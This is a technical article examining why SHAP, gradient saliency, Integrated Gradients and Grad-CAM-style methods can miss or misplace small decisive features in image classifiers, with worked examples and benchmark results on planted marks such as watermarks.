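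Halving a 224 by 224 pixel image eight times gives cells of 14 by 14 pixels, slightly larger than the 12 by 12 pixel mark. A complete expansion to that depth takes 43,690 runs, and going down to single pixels would take on the order of 2.5 billion. Typical budgets are far lower. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 runs, and its two examples use 100 and 5,000. Rashid and colleagues tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000.

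The algorithm can work with such budgets because it doesn't split every region. Rashid and colleagues say it splits the region with the largest total score. The code in SHAP's *_partition.py* differs slightly. It keeps a queue with a separate entry for each rectangle in each context, and ranks the entries by the absolute change in output times a weight that halves at every level. It then splits the top entry, which takes two runs.

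If the mark alone decides the output, only rectangles that contain some of it ever change the output, and the whole budget goes to them. Following the mark down to depth d then takes 2 × (2^d − 1) runs:

| Halvings | Cell size in pixels | Runs for a complete expansion | Runs to follow a lone mark | Mark's share of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 10 | 6 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 56 × 56 | 170 | 30 | 4.6% |
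| 6 | 28 × 28 | 2,730 | 126 | 18% |
| 8 | 14 × 14 | 43,690 | 510 | 73% |

The code defaults to 500 runs, two of which go to the complete image and the baseline. That would be just enough to put nearly all of the score in the 14 by 14 cell, and about 72% of it on the mark's own pixels. With 100 runs, the score would cover a cell of 28 by 28 pixels or a rectangle twice that size. Only about 14% of it would fall on the mark, though a user would still see which corner to check.

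These shares assume that the mark lies inside one cell, but a randomly placed 12 by 12 mark fits inside a 14 by 14 cell only about 5% of the time. Splitting the mark across cells makes little difference for this detector, however. A mark in the exact centre of the image would be split into four pieces with a score of 1/4 each, and the search would take no longer. LIME would give each piece 1/8.

### Where the search loses the mark

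A real network also responds to the rest of the image and to the masks themselves. Suppose that revealing any rectangle shifts the output by about 0.3 up or down, for reasons unrelated to the mark, while revealing the mark shifts it by 1. The algorithm then also has to split hundreds of irrelevant entries, because a large rectangle with a small effect can rank above a small rectangle with a large one. Reaching the 14 by 14 cell would take roughly 3,100 runs instead of 510. With the default 500 runs, the algorithm would narrow the mark's score only to a 28 by 28 cell.

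The mark in that example is blurred but still visible, but it can disappear entirely if something near it has the opposite effect. Suppose the timestamp in the top-left corner of an X-ray raises the output for "cancer" by 0.4, and a hospital label beside it lowers the output by 0.4. The two effects cancel whenever the top-left quarter appears as a whole. The quarter therefore goes to the back of the queue in every context, the budget runs out before SHAP splits it, and the map is blank in that corner. Exact Shapley values would be +0.4 for the timestamp and −0.4 for the label.

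Adaptive splitting therefore saves runs only if every larger rectangle that contains the mark already stands out. This requirement is harder to meet for small features than for large ones. An object that fills a quarter of the image can stand out after two cuts, but a 12 by 12 mark has to stand out eight times in a row, and the first few rectangles contain many other things that could hide its effect.

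When the budget runs out, the algorithm divides each rectangle's remaining score evenly among its pixels. SHAP's *Partition explainer* accepts this for images, stating that the algorithm often leaves credit on whole groups and that this works well where it makes sense to credit a contiguous chunk of the input. Crediting a whole chunk makes sense for a dog or a boat, but much less for a timestamp, whose surroundings the network may ignore.

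More runs help, but each additional halving doubles the number needed, even in the ideal case. With the 10,000 runs in SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition explainer*, the algorithm could follow a lone mark through 12 halvings, to a cell of 3.5 by 3.5 pixels. It still couldn't reliably find the timestamp that cancels out with its neighbour, because thousands of other entries would probably rank higher.

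### Cutting along the image's own structure

ShapBPT, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, keeps the Owen formula and the adaptive search but replaces the rectangles. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

where all three quantities refer to the merged region. The history of these merges forms a tree, which the algorithm then follows from the top down. Regions of even colour merge early, so the last merges, and hence the first cuts, tend to follow strong colour borders.

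The advantage is very large for some small marks. If the 12 by 12 mark is a white square on a plain black background, the pixels of each colour all merge together before any black region merges with a white one. The first cut then separates the mark from everything else, and two runs are enough to give it the whole score, while the Partition Explainer would need 510 runs to reach a cell that is still slightly too big. A faint mark doesn't have this advantage, because it merges with its surroundings almost at once. In a test on 100 photographs, removing colour from the merging rule lowered the best overlap between map and object by 24%, which suggests how much the tree depends on visible contrast.

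Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with several gradient-based methods, and with the Partition Explainer and LIME at equal budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. At those budgets, LIME used 20, 100 and 200 patches. They ran seven experiments with 274 to 621 images each, covering ordinary photo classifiers, an object detector, a network that recognises facial attributes and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. They scored the maps by insertion and deletion, as in the test of LIME on scanned pages, and by two measures of how well the map overlapped with an outline of the object.

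On average, ShapBPT did best on all four scores, and with only 100 runs it beat most of the other methods. But for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, the Partition Explainer did slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion.

Rashid and colleagues recognise that an outline of the object is doubtful ground truth. Their second experiment, E2, avoids this by replacing the network with a formula that returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct map is the outline itself. On 574 photographs, ShapBPT scored better than the Partition Explainer at all three budgets. In a repeat of the test with budgets from 100 to 2,000 runs, the Partition Explainer needed a much larger budget than ShapBPT to reach similar scores.

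E2 is good evidence that cutting along colour borders speeds up the search, but it tests the search under two easy conditions that real networks don't provide. First, the formula is linear, and Owen and Shapley values are identical for linear models, according to SHAP's documentation, so the grouping cannot distort the scores. Second, any rectangle that contains part of the object raises the output in proportion to how much it contains, and nothing else in the image cancels the increase.

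None of the seven experiments varied the size of the object, and Rashid and colleagues don't break down the results by size. The hazelnut test probably comes closest to testing small features, and ShapBPT outlined the defects much better than its competitors did. But the output in that test was a measure of reconstruction error, not a classifier's output. Repeating E2 with a 12 by 12 square in place of the object would take little compute because it needs no network, and it would measure how much of ShapBPT's advantage remains for a small, low-contrast target.

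Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four photographs. The students put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the Partition Explainer in 6%. They said they liked crisp maps with little noise, so they were judging how plausible the maps looked. The photographs showed a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench, with no hidden mark for the students to find.

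### When the baseline contains the feature

Like LIME, SHAP gives no score to a feature that matches the baseline. The same is true of the gradient-based version, even though it never hides a patch. Captum, a PyTorch library of explanation methods, multiplies each gradient by the difference between input and baseline, and that difference is zero for a white mark on a white baseline.

SHAP's image tools can fill hidden areas with a fixed colour, a blurred copy of the image, or inpainting based on the surrounding visible pixels. A wide blur works well for small marks. The blur in SHAP's examples averages over a window of 128 by 128 pixels, which reduces a 12 by 12 white square on black to less than 1% of its brightness. A window of 5 by 5 pixels would leave the central 8 by 8 pixels fully white, and a detector might still respond to them. If a cut leaves half of the mark visible, inpainting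 may extend that half into the hidden area and partly restore the mark.

Teneggi and colleagues use the average of the training images as their baseline. This common choice is risky for marks that always appear in the same place. If half of the training X-rays have the timestamp in the top-left corner, the average X-ray has a half-strength timestamp there. A network that responds to a half-strength timestamp would return "cancer" for the baseline and every masked copy, so the whole map would be zero.

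Using many separate background images instead of their average mostly solves this. Half of them would contain the timestamp, so the model's average output on them would be 0.5, and the timestamp would get the remaining 0.5. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) made this change to DeepExplainer, which originally used the average input as its reference.

Separate background images can also show that a missing feature affected the output. An X-ray without the timestamp gets an output of 0, which is 0.5 below the average, and the algorithm assigns that −0.5 to the empty corner. With a black baseline, the corner would score zero, because it is already black and no masked copy would contain a timestamp.

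A quick check is to compare the base value, which is the classifier's confidence on the baseline image, with its confidence on the original. If the two are close, there is almost no difference for SHAP to attribute, and the baseline may well contain the decisive feature.

### What the axioms guarantee about location

Users often prefer SHAP because Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the base value (efficiency). A region's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model (linearity). Two regions that have the same effect in every combination get the same score (symmetry), and a region that never has any effect gets zero (dummy).

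The dummy axiom is the most useful one for finding a small mark because it gives a score of zero to regions the network ignores. But it applies only to exact Shapley values and to the regions the user has chosen. If a superpixel contains both the mark and some blank paper, the axiom does not determine how to divide the score between them. The Partition Explainer's scores add up correctly for any number of model evaluations, but when it stops at a 28 by 28 cell, 640 of the 784 highlighted pixels may have no effect on the network.

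Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the dummy axiom is unsuitable for pixels. They conclude that every pixel in an important region gets a score near zero, because removing any single pixel may not change the network's output while its neighbours remain. This seems to overstate the problem. Suppose a detector recognises the mark whenever at least 100 of its 144 pixels are visible. Removing one pixel from the complete mark changes nothing, but that pixel matters in combinations where exactly 99 others are visible. By symmetry each pixel gets 1/144, or about 0.007, and the whole mark still gets 1. Scores this small are hard to estimate from a few hundred runs, which is a good practical reason to group pixels. Zhou, Xiao and Weng build their groups from detected edges and report more precise maps than with rectangles or SLIC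 superpixels.

A region can get a SHAP score of zero and still have a large effect on the output. The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because it only requires that regions with no effect score zero. Suppose a network outputs 1 to flag a scanned page if exactly one of two stamps is visible, and 0 otherwise. On a page with both stamps, the output is 0. When SHAP adds the stamps one at a time, the first raises the output to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0, so each stamp's average contribution over both orders is zero. Even an exact SHAP map of the page would therefore be blank, although covering either stamp would change the output.

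## When do gradient saliency maps hide or misplace a small feature?

A plain gradient map scores every pixel separately and needs no masking, so patch borders and replacement colours can't hide a 12 by 12 pixel mark. But it measures the effect of a tiny change to the image, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the mark.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

Let F(x) be a network's score for one class on image x, and let x_i be the value of pixel i. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 attribution methods, define the plain gradient map as

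M_i = |∂F(x) / ∂x_i|

If M_i is 3, changing the pixel by 0.01 changes the class score by about 0.03.

A common variant, gradient times input, gives each pixel the score x_i × ∂F(x)/∂x_i. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes this as a natural extension of how people inspect linear models, where they multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its score is always zero.

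Gradients can differ greatly between two almost identical images, because training rewards correct answers and not smooth gradients. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients over N copies of the image, each with different random noise g_n:

R_i = (1/N) Σ_n ∂F(x + g_n) / ∂x_i

Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range.

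Averaging gradients over copies of the image can make a small feature stand out much more. Suppose each of the mark's 144 pixels has a gradient of 1, while the gradients of the other 50,032 pixels fluctuate around zero with an average size of 0.1. The mark holds only 2.8% of the map's total score. If the fluctuations are independent from copy to copy, averaging 50 copies makes them about seven times smaller and raises the mark's share to 17%.

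### Saturation

SmoothGrad can't help if the mark's gradient is zero to begin with. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f(s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s)

Let s be the amount of evidence in the mark. The output rises from 0 to 1 as s rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At s = 2 the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map shows nothing at the mark, and neither does gradient times input. But removing the mark would reduce s to 0 and the output from 1 to 0.

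A faint mark with s = 0.8 has a gradient of 1, so the map can show a faint timestamp and miss a clearly printed one.

SmoothGrad would reveal the mark only if the noise sometimes pushed s below 1. Suppose all 144 pixels are white and s is twice their average brightness, so s starts at 2. Noise of 15% per pixel mostly cancels out in the average, so s varies by only about 0.025, and it would have to fall by 40 times that amount to reach 1.

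Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found the same flattening in Inception V4, a large image classifier. As they faded a photograph in from a blank image, the score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed.

Gradients are rarely exactly zero across a whole image, and software usually rescales a saliency map so that its highest value is bright. If the gradient at the small feature is close to zero, weak gradients elsewhere can look bright. The map then looks normal but highlights the wrong places.

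A confident prediction doesn't necessarily hide a small feature. In a two-class network, converting the score into a probability p multiplies every pixel's gradient by p(1 − p). At p = 0.999, this shrinks the gradients about a thousandfold, but the map's pattern stays the same and rescaling restores it. The feature disappears only if the network's response to the feature itself has levelled off.

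### How Integrated Gradients repairs saturation

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

At α = 0 the image is the baseline, often plain black, and at α = 1 it is the original. In the example with s = 2, the gradient on the mark is nonzero in the first half of the path, while s rises from 0 to 1, and zero in the second half. Each of the mark's 144 pixels gets a score of 1/144, so the mark as a whole gets 1.

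As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral in steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5%. As with SHAP's GradientExplainer, too few steps can miss a mark that the network responds to abruptly. But the sum of the scores then falls short of F(x) − F(x′), so the user can see that more steps are needed, which isn't possible with the plain gradient.

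Integrated Gradients also divides credit between two marks differently from SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that returns the smaller of two values, which are 1 and 3 in the image and both 0 in the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first value because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to image, while Shapley values split the credit equally. If a detector's output depends in this way on the weaker or the stronger of two marks, Integrated Gradients hides the other mark.

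### Pixels that match the baseline

Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to a mark that matches the baseline, such as a black mark with a black baseline, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero.

Completeness doesn't prevent this, because the attribution for a mark can go to the pixels around it. Suppose a network recognises a black square on white paper by subtracting the square's brightness from the brightness of a strip around it. The output is 0 on an all-black baseline and 1 on the page, and the strip gets the whole score while the square gets zero. With an all-white baseline, the reverse happens. So the same network can appear to rely on the mark or on the paper around it, depending on the baseline.

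This may matter for a map that Sundararajan and colleagues made of a retina photograph using a black baseline. The edges of the lesions had positive scores and the interiors negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. But if the lesions were darker than the surrounding tissue, a network that detects dark spots by contrast would produce the same pattern with that baseline.

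Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a plain-colour baseline. The image most different from the original avoids matching its colours, but it represents absence poorly because it still contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy highlights fine detail more than even areas, so it should suit thin printed text better than a plain square. Random noise can match a pixel by chance, so users need to average over many noise images. Averaging over training images gives expected gradients, the method behind SHAP's GradientExplainer, but this method needs more samples to converge.

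Another test of expected gradients used handwritten digits with a planted feature. The brightness of a patch in the top-left corner indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied on it heavily, and expected gradients highlighted it. An edge detector, which ignores the network, outlined the digit instead, and its output looked more sensible. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would have to give the patch zero attribution on every picture of a 0, because the patch in those pictures is the same black as the baseline.

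### Feature leakage

A gradient map can also highlight places where the decisive feature is absent. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) demonstrated this with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

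The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the line pattern almost never changed the predicted class. Yet the gradient maps of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks. This happened with both a ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images that always had the digit in the top block. The gradient maps then highlighted the digit and not the lines.

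They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each example has d blocks, and one of the first d/2 contains a signal whose sign gives the class. The other blocks contain only weak noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they found a solution that separates the classes by the largest possible margin and whose gradient is equally large in all of the first d/2 blocks. The gradient is zero in the remaining blocks, where the signal never appears.

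This solution applies the same weights to every block that could contain the signal and adds up the results. That is enough to classify the example, because only one of those blocks contains a signal. But the same change to any of them would change the sum by the same amount, so the gradient can't show which one holds the signal. In a test with ten blocks, a trained network weighted all five possible positions equally, as the theorem predicts.

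Leakage is especially bad for a small feature that can appear in many places. The 12 by 12 mark can occupy 324 non-overlapping positions in a 224 by 224 image. If the gradient were equally strong in all of them, the actual mark would hold 0.31% of the map's score, barely more than the 0.29% it would get by chance. A timestamp that is always in the same corner should cause little leakage, but a distant traffic light could cause a lot.

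If the noise in the simplified task were zero, multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem, because the blocks without a signal would contain only zeros. In BlockMNIST, however, the second block contains visible lines. Shah and colleagues found leakage on this dataset in Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods, including occlusion, which covers small areas in turn and records how the output changes.

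The occlusion result suggests that the networks' scores do respond to the line pattern, even though the predicted class hardly ever depends on it. In that sense the maps reflect a real sensitivity, but they mislead a user who takes a highlight to mean that the evidence is there. How serious leakage looks also depends on the scoring rule. Zhou and colleagues count attribution as correct anywhere a mark could have appeared, so a map with complete leakage could get a perfect result in their test.

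Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered within a fixed limit to cause mistakes, largely removed the leakage. Shah and colleagues found that the gradient maps of these "robust" networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the lines.

They found a similar contrast on ordinary photographs. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest, then compared the two. For standard ResNets on two photograph collections, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever fewer than about 40% of pixels were kept. For robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. This test is less conclusive than BlockMNIST because the new networks may have learned to use different features from the original ones.

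Robust training doesn't help someone who needs to examine an existing classifier, because it produces a different network, which is usually less accurate and may not use the same mark. On BlockMNIST, the ResNet-18 was trained to withstand changes with a total (Euclidean) size of up to 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such changes can erase a 12 by 12 pixel mark with a contrast below about 0.17. A network that withstands them can't depend on a mark that faint, so its clean map would not show whether the original network did.

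### Grad-CAM's coarse grid

Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. That layer contains many feature maps, grids that record how strongly the network responds to some pattern at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score y over all Z cells of each feature map A^k:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y / ∂A^k_ij

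They then use these averages as weights to combine the feature maps:

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

The last step sets negative values to zero, so a small feature that counts against the class disappears from the map.

The grid is typically 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an image 224 pixels wide. On the coarser grid, which Zech and colleagues used for their maps, the 12 by 12 pixel mark fills at most 14% of a cell and fits inside a single cell only about half the time.

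Software then smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which spreads the highlight further. If only the cell centred on the mark is active, about 12% of the final score falls on the mark. Selvaraju and colleagues draw a box around an object by keeping everything above 15% of the map's peak. Here that box would be about 54 pixels wide and cover 20 times the area of the mark. *Region-CAM* (2025) also reports that maps made from the last layer highlight too much background around small objects.

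Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a detailed pixel-level map from a method called guided backpropagation, and the result looks much sharper. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to show the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat, where Grad-CAM showed only the cat. But according to *Saliency Maps*, both guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed a check of whether maps depend on the trained model at all. The sharp edges may therefore come from the image and not from the network's use of it.

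### Highlights in areas the network cannot use

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, so it can highlight a feature the network doesn't use, which is a more serious error than blur. Suppose one feature map responds to printed text, and an X-ray has a timestamp in one corner and a patient label in another. The network uses only the timestamp, so the gradient is 1 in the timestamp's cell and 0 in the other 48. Grad-CAM averages this to 1/49 and applies that weight to every cell, so it highlights the label as strongly as the timestamp.

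Averaging the gradients can also remove the timestamp from the map. If text anywhere else slightly lowers the score, with a gradient of −0.03 in each of the other 48 cells, the average is negative. The timestamp's cell then gets a negative value, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. This is more likely with a small feature than a large one because fewer cells have positive gradients to offset the negative ones.

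In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested the first kind of error on a realistic network. They modified VGG16, a standard photograph classifier, so that the bottom 54 rows of the image, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network's top five answers still included the correct class for 87.0% of test photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. They then gave it images with one object in the usable part and another of the same class at the bottom.

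Grad-CAM highlighted part of the unusable area. It scored 22.7 on one set of images and 21.6 on the other, where 0 is correct and 100 means that the whole map lies in that area. The score compares the square roots of summed squared map values, so a uniform map would get 49. Grad-CAM scored well below that but was still clearly wrong. Five related methods scored between 18.5 and 32.7, and EigenCAM scored above 50.

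Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved, for a simpler network with random weights, that Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image has any content, including areas the network can't use. The proof covers only untrained networks, but the experiment shows that a trained network can have the same problem.

The problem doesn't affect ResNet-50, which averages each feature map over all positions just before its final layer. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and averaging it loses nothing. VGG16 has separate weights for each position, so its gradients can differ between cells.

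HiResCAM avoids the averaging by multiplying each cell's value by that cell's own gradient, and it scored exactly 0 in the test. *On Thin Ice* (2025) used HiResCAM and a similar method, LayerCAM, to explain animal detections in aerial photographs because the animals are often small and faint.

But a cell can respond to parts of the image well outside its own square. In the modified VGG16, only the top 5 of the 14 rows of cells could affect the output. Those rows cover the top 80 rows of pixels, yet pixels down to row 170 could influence them. HiResCAM would therefore show any evidence between about rows 90 and 170 too high up, or not at all. The experiment didn't measure this error, which may be small if cells respond mainly to what is near their centre.

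### Combining shallow and deep layers

Earlier layers have finer grids. In a 56 by 56 grid, each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels, so the 12 by 12 mark is three cells wide. But maps from such layers are noisy and less specific to the class. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Poly-CAM, one of several methods that try to combine the detail of early layers with the class information of later ones.

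*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) introduces RefineCAM, which does this by making one map from a shallow layer and one from each deeper layer in a chosen list, enlarging them all to the size of the image, and multiplying them pixel by pixel. A pixel stays bright only if every map highlights it.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ARCC, their own score from 0 to 1, in which higher is better. Each entry below gives the score of the shallow map alone, followed by the score with RefineCAM:

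| Method | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

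On the three convolutional networks (all but Swin-Tiny), the first four methods gained 0.08 on average. Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps already show fine detail, got worse on every network.

These gains are relative to noisy shallow maps, and the table doesn't compare RefineCAM with the coarse last-layer maps people normally use. ARCC also gives higher scores to compact maps, which multiplication tends to produce. The scores are averages over ordinary photographs, so they don't show whether RefineCAM is better at finding small features.

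RefineCAM could even be worse at finding a mark that is not the brightest part of the map. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover a region that the original maps omit. Multiplying the maps also exaggerates differences in brightness. If an object scores 0.9 in each of four maps and the mark scores 0.5, their products are 0.66 and 0.06, so the mark goes from about half as bright as the object to about a tenth as bright. A geometric mean would keep the original ratio. It had a lower ARCC score than multiplication for four of the five methods, but it may be better for finding a secondary clue.

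*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* explains that ordinary class activation maps include features that similar classes share. Finer-CAM instead maps the difference between the target class's score and the scores of similar classes, which should favour a small detail that distinguishes one bird species from another. It still can't locate that detail more precisely than the underlying grid allows.

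### How far this applies to vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. The arguments about saturation and baselines still apply, because they follow from the formulas, whatever the type of network. Feature leakage seems likely too, but Shah and colleagues tested only fully connected and convolutional networks.

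Grad-CAM carries over less directly to transformers because they have no single equivalent of a convolutional feature map. Researchers can use tokens from before or after attention, the attention weights, or several other quantities, and each choice gives the map a different meaning. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to transformers and found that most didn't fully explain how they had adapted the method.

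A saliency map can be blank if it is computed from the wrong layer. Many vision transformers classify the image from a single class token. After the last block of layers, the patch tokens no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero. Tokens from earlier in the network do have gradients, but attention has already mixed information from across the image into them, so a highlighted patch may reflect a feature elsewhere in the image.

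A standard vision transformer has the same size grid in every layer. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, that grid is 14 by 14 tokens, so combining layers, as RefineCAM does, can't produce cells smaller than a patch. Swin-Tiny, another transformer, has finer grids in its early layers, but RefineCAM still lowered the scores of four of the five methods on it.

Nishankar and colleagues compared the 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored best on most transformers when the map only had to match a box around the object. A stricter test with pixel-level outlines showed that much of this success came from the leniency of the box test. Gradient-based methods also did worse on Swin networks, which restrict attention to local windows. A method that finds a small mark in a ResNet-50 therefore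 needs to be retested before anyone relies on it for a transformer.

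## Which methods find a planted feature when the right answer is known?

In six studies, researchers compared several methods on networks whose decisive feature they already knew. Between them, they used the name "SHAP" for all four algorithms described earlier and for Shapley value sampling, which averages a feature's contribution over randomly chosen orders of adding the features.

### Forcing the network to use the mark

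Adding a mark to the images of one class does not guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark that placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched their class. A network trained on those images could classify them accurately from either the animal or the background alone. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right, although the benchmark's creators assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background.

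Label reassignment can force a network to use a planted feature by making the original photograph useless for predicting the label. Zhou and colleagues take photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability r and switch it otherwise. They then add an artefact to every image whose new label is "positive". A network that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, so the limit is 50% when r = 0.5. At that setting, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images by luck is less than 1 in 10^43, so a network that reaches it must be using the artefact.

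The ground truth is the "joint effective region", which contains every pixel that any version of the artefact could have changed. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image may be correct.

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch. Each network had to distinguish one pair of similar species, with r = 0.5 and one of five artefacts. Four of these were broad changes: blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of random noise. The fifth and smallest was a watermark, the text "IMG" followed by four random digits, placed randomly inside a fixed rectangle. The comparison used only the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, about 70% of the total.

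The five methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME with its default quickshift patches, and SHAP's GradientExplainer with the whole test set as background images. For each map, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the total absolute score that fell inside the joint effective region. A perfect map would have 100% there, whatever the region's size.

No method consistently had close to 100% of its score inside the planted region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its score inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A pixel inside the region therefore had roughly 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it. This is well above chance, but almost a third of the score still fell on pixels that could not help predict the label.

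### Results for the watermark

The maps showed the evidence more often when it was a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the text and outputs "negative" by default when there is none. LIME has an additional difficulty, because masking can hide a watermark but can't add one where there is none.

They also examined the networks at intermediate stages of training. As accuracy rises above 50%, a network must be relying more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the score should rise too. This trend was most consistent for SHAP on the watermark, and was weak or noisy for the other methods and artefacts.

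Another test varied the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels but kept the rectangle the same, so the chance level did not change. SHAP's score rose with font size, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. This is the study's most direct evidence that smaller marks are harder to find with SHAP, which is worrying because users most need maps for marks they would not notice themselves.

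Finally, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds themselves became useful evidence again. They derived a minimum share for the watermark by treating the watermark and the rest of the photograph as two players whose joint output is the network's accuracy. With neither, accuracy is 50%. With the watermark, alone or together with the birds, a near-perfect network reaches 100%. With the birds alone, it reaches at most r. The watermark's Shapley value is therefore at least

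½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = 0.75 − r/2

The two players' scores add up to 0.5, so the watermark's fraction of that total is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, for example, the watermark should get at least 70% of the total.

SHAP's score for the watermark fell clearly as r rose, as it should. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on images with the watermark. For the other artefacts, not even SHAP showed this trend. This test is less decisive than the one with random labels because the formula divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while a map divides up the output for one image.

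The scoring rule in all four tests has two limitations for small marks. It credits any score inside the rectangle, so it can't show whether a map located the text or only the area around it. It also adds up faint scores over the rest of the image. In the earlier example, a 12 by 12 pixel mark was ten times as bright as the rest of the map but had only 2.8% of the total. A person could easily see that mark, but the map would score very badly under this rule.

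Before a method is used to interpret a real network, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it.

### h-Shap: crosses, infected cells and traffic lights

Teneggi and colleagues developed h-Shap, a version of SHAP for images in which one small object decides the answer. It divides the image into four quadrants and calculates their exact Shapley values, which takes only 16 runs of the classifier, one for each combination of quadrants. It discards quadrants that score no higher than a threshold and divides each remaining one in the same way, with the rest of the image masked. It stops at a minimum patch size that the user chooses and gives every pixel in the remaining patches the same score.

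The search assumes that the classifier outputs "positive" whenever at least one positive patch is visible. For instance, a blood smear counts as infected if it contains one infected cell. Under this assumption, a quadrant with a score of zero can't contain anything relevant, so h-Shap can skip it.

Getting from a 224 by 224 image to a 14 by 14 patch takes four divisions. If only one patch matters, that is at most 64 runs, compared with 510 for the Partition Explainer.

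But h-Shap can miss a feature completely if the assumption fails. Suppose a classifier needs two stamps in different quadrants. Each of those quadrants first gets a score of 1/2, so h-Shap examines both. It then masks everything outside the quadrant it is dividing, which hides the other stamp. The output stays at 0, so every smaller patch scores 0 and the map is blank.

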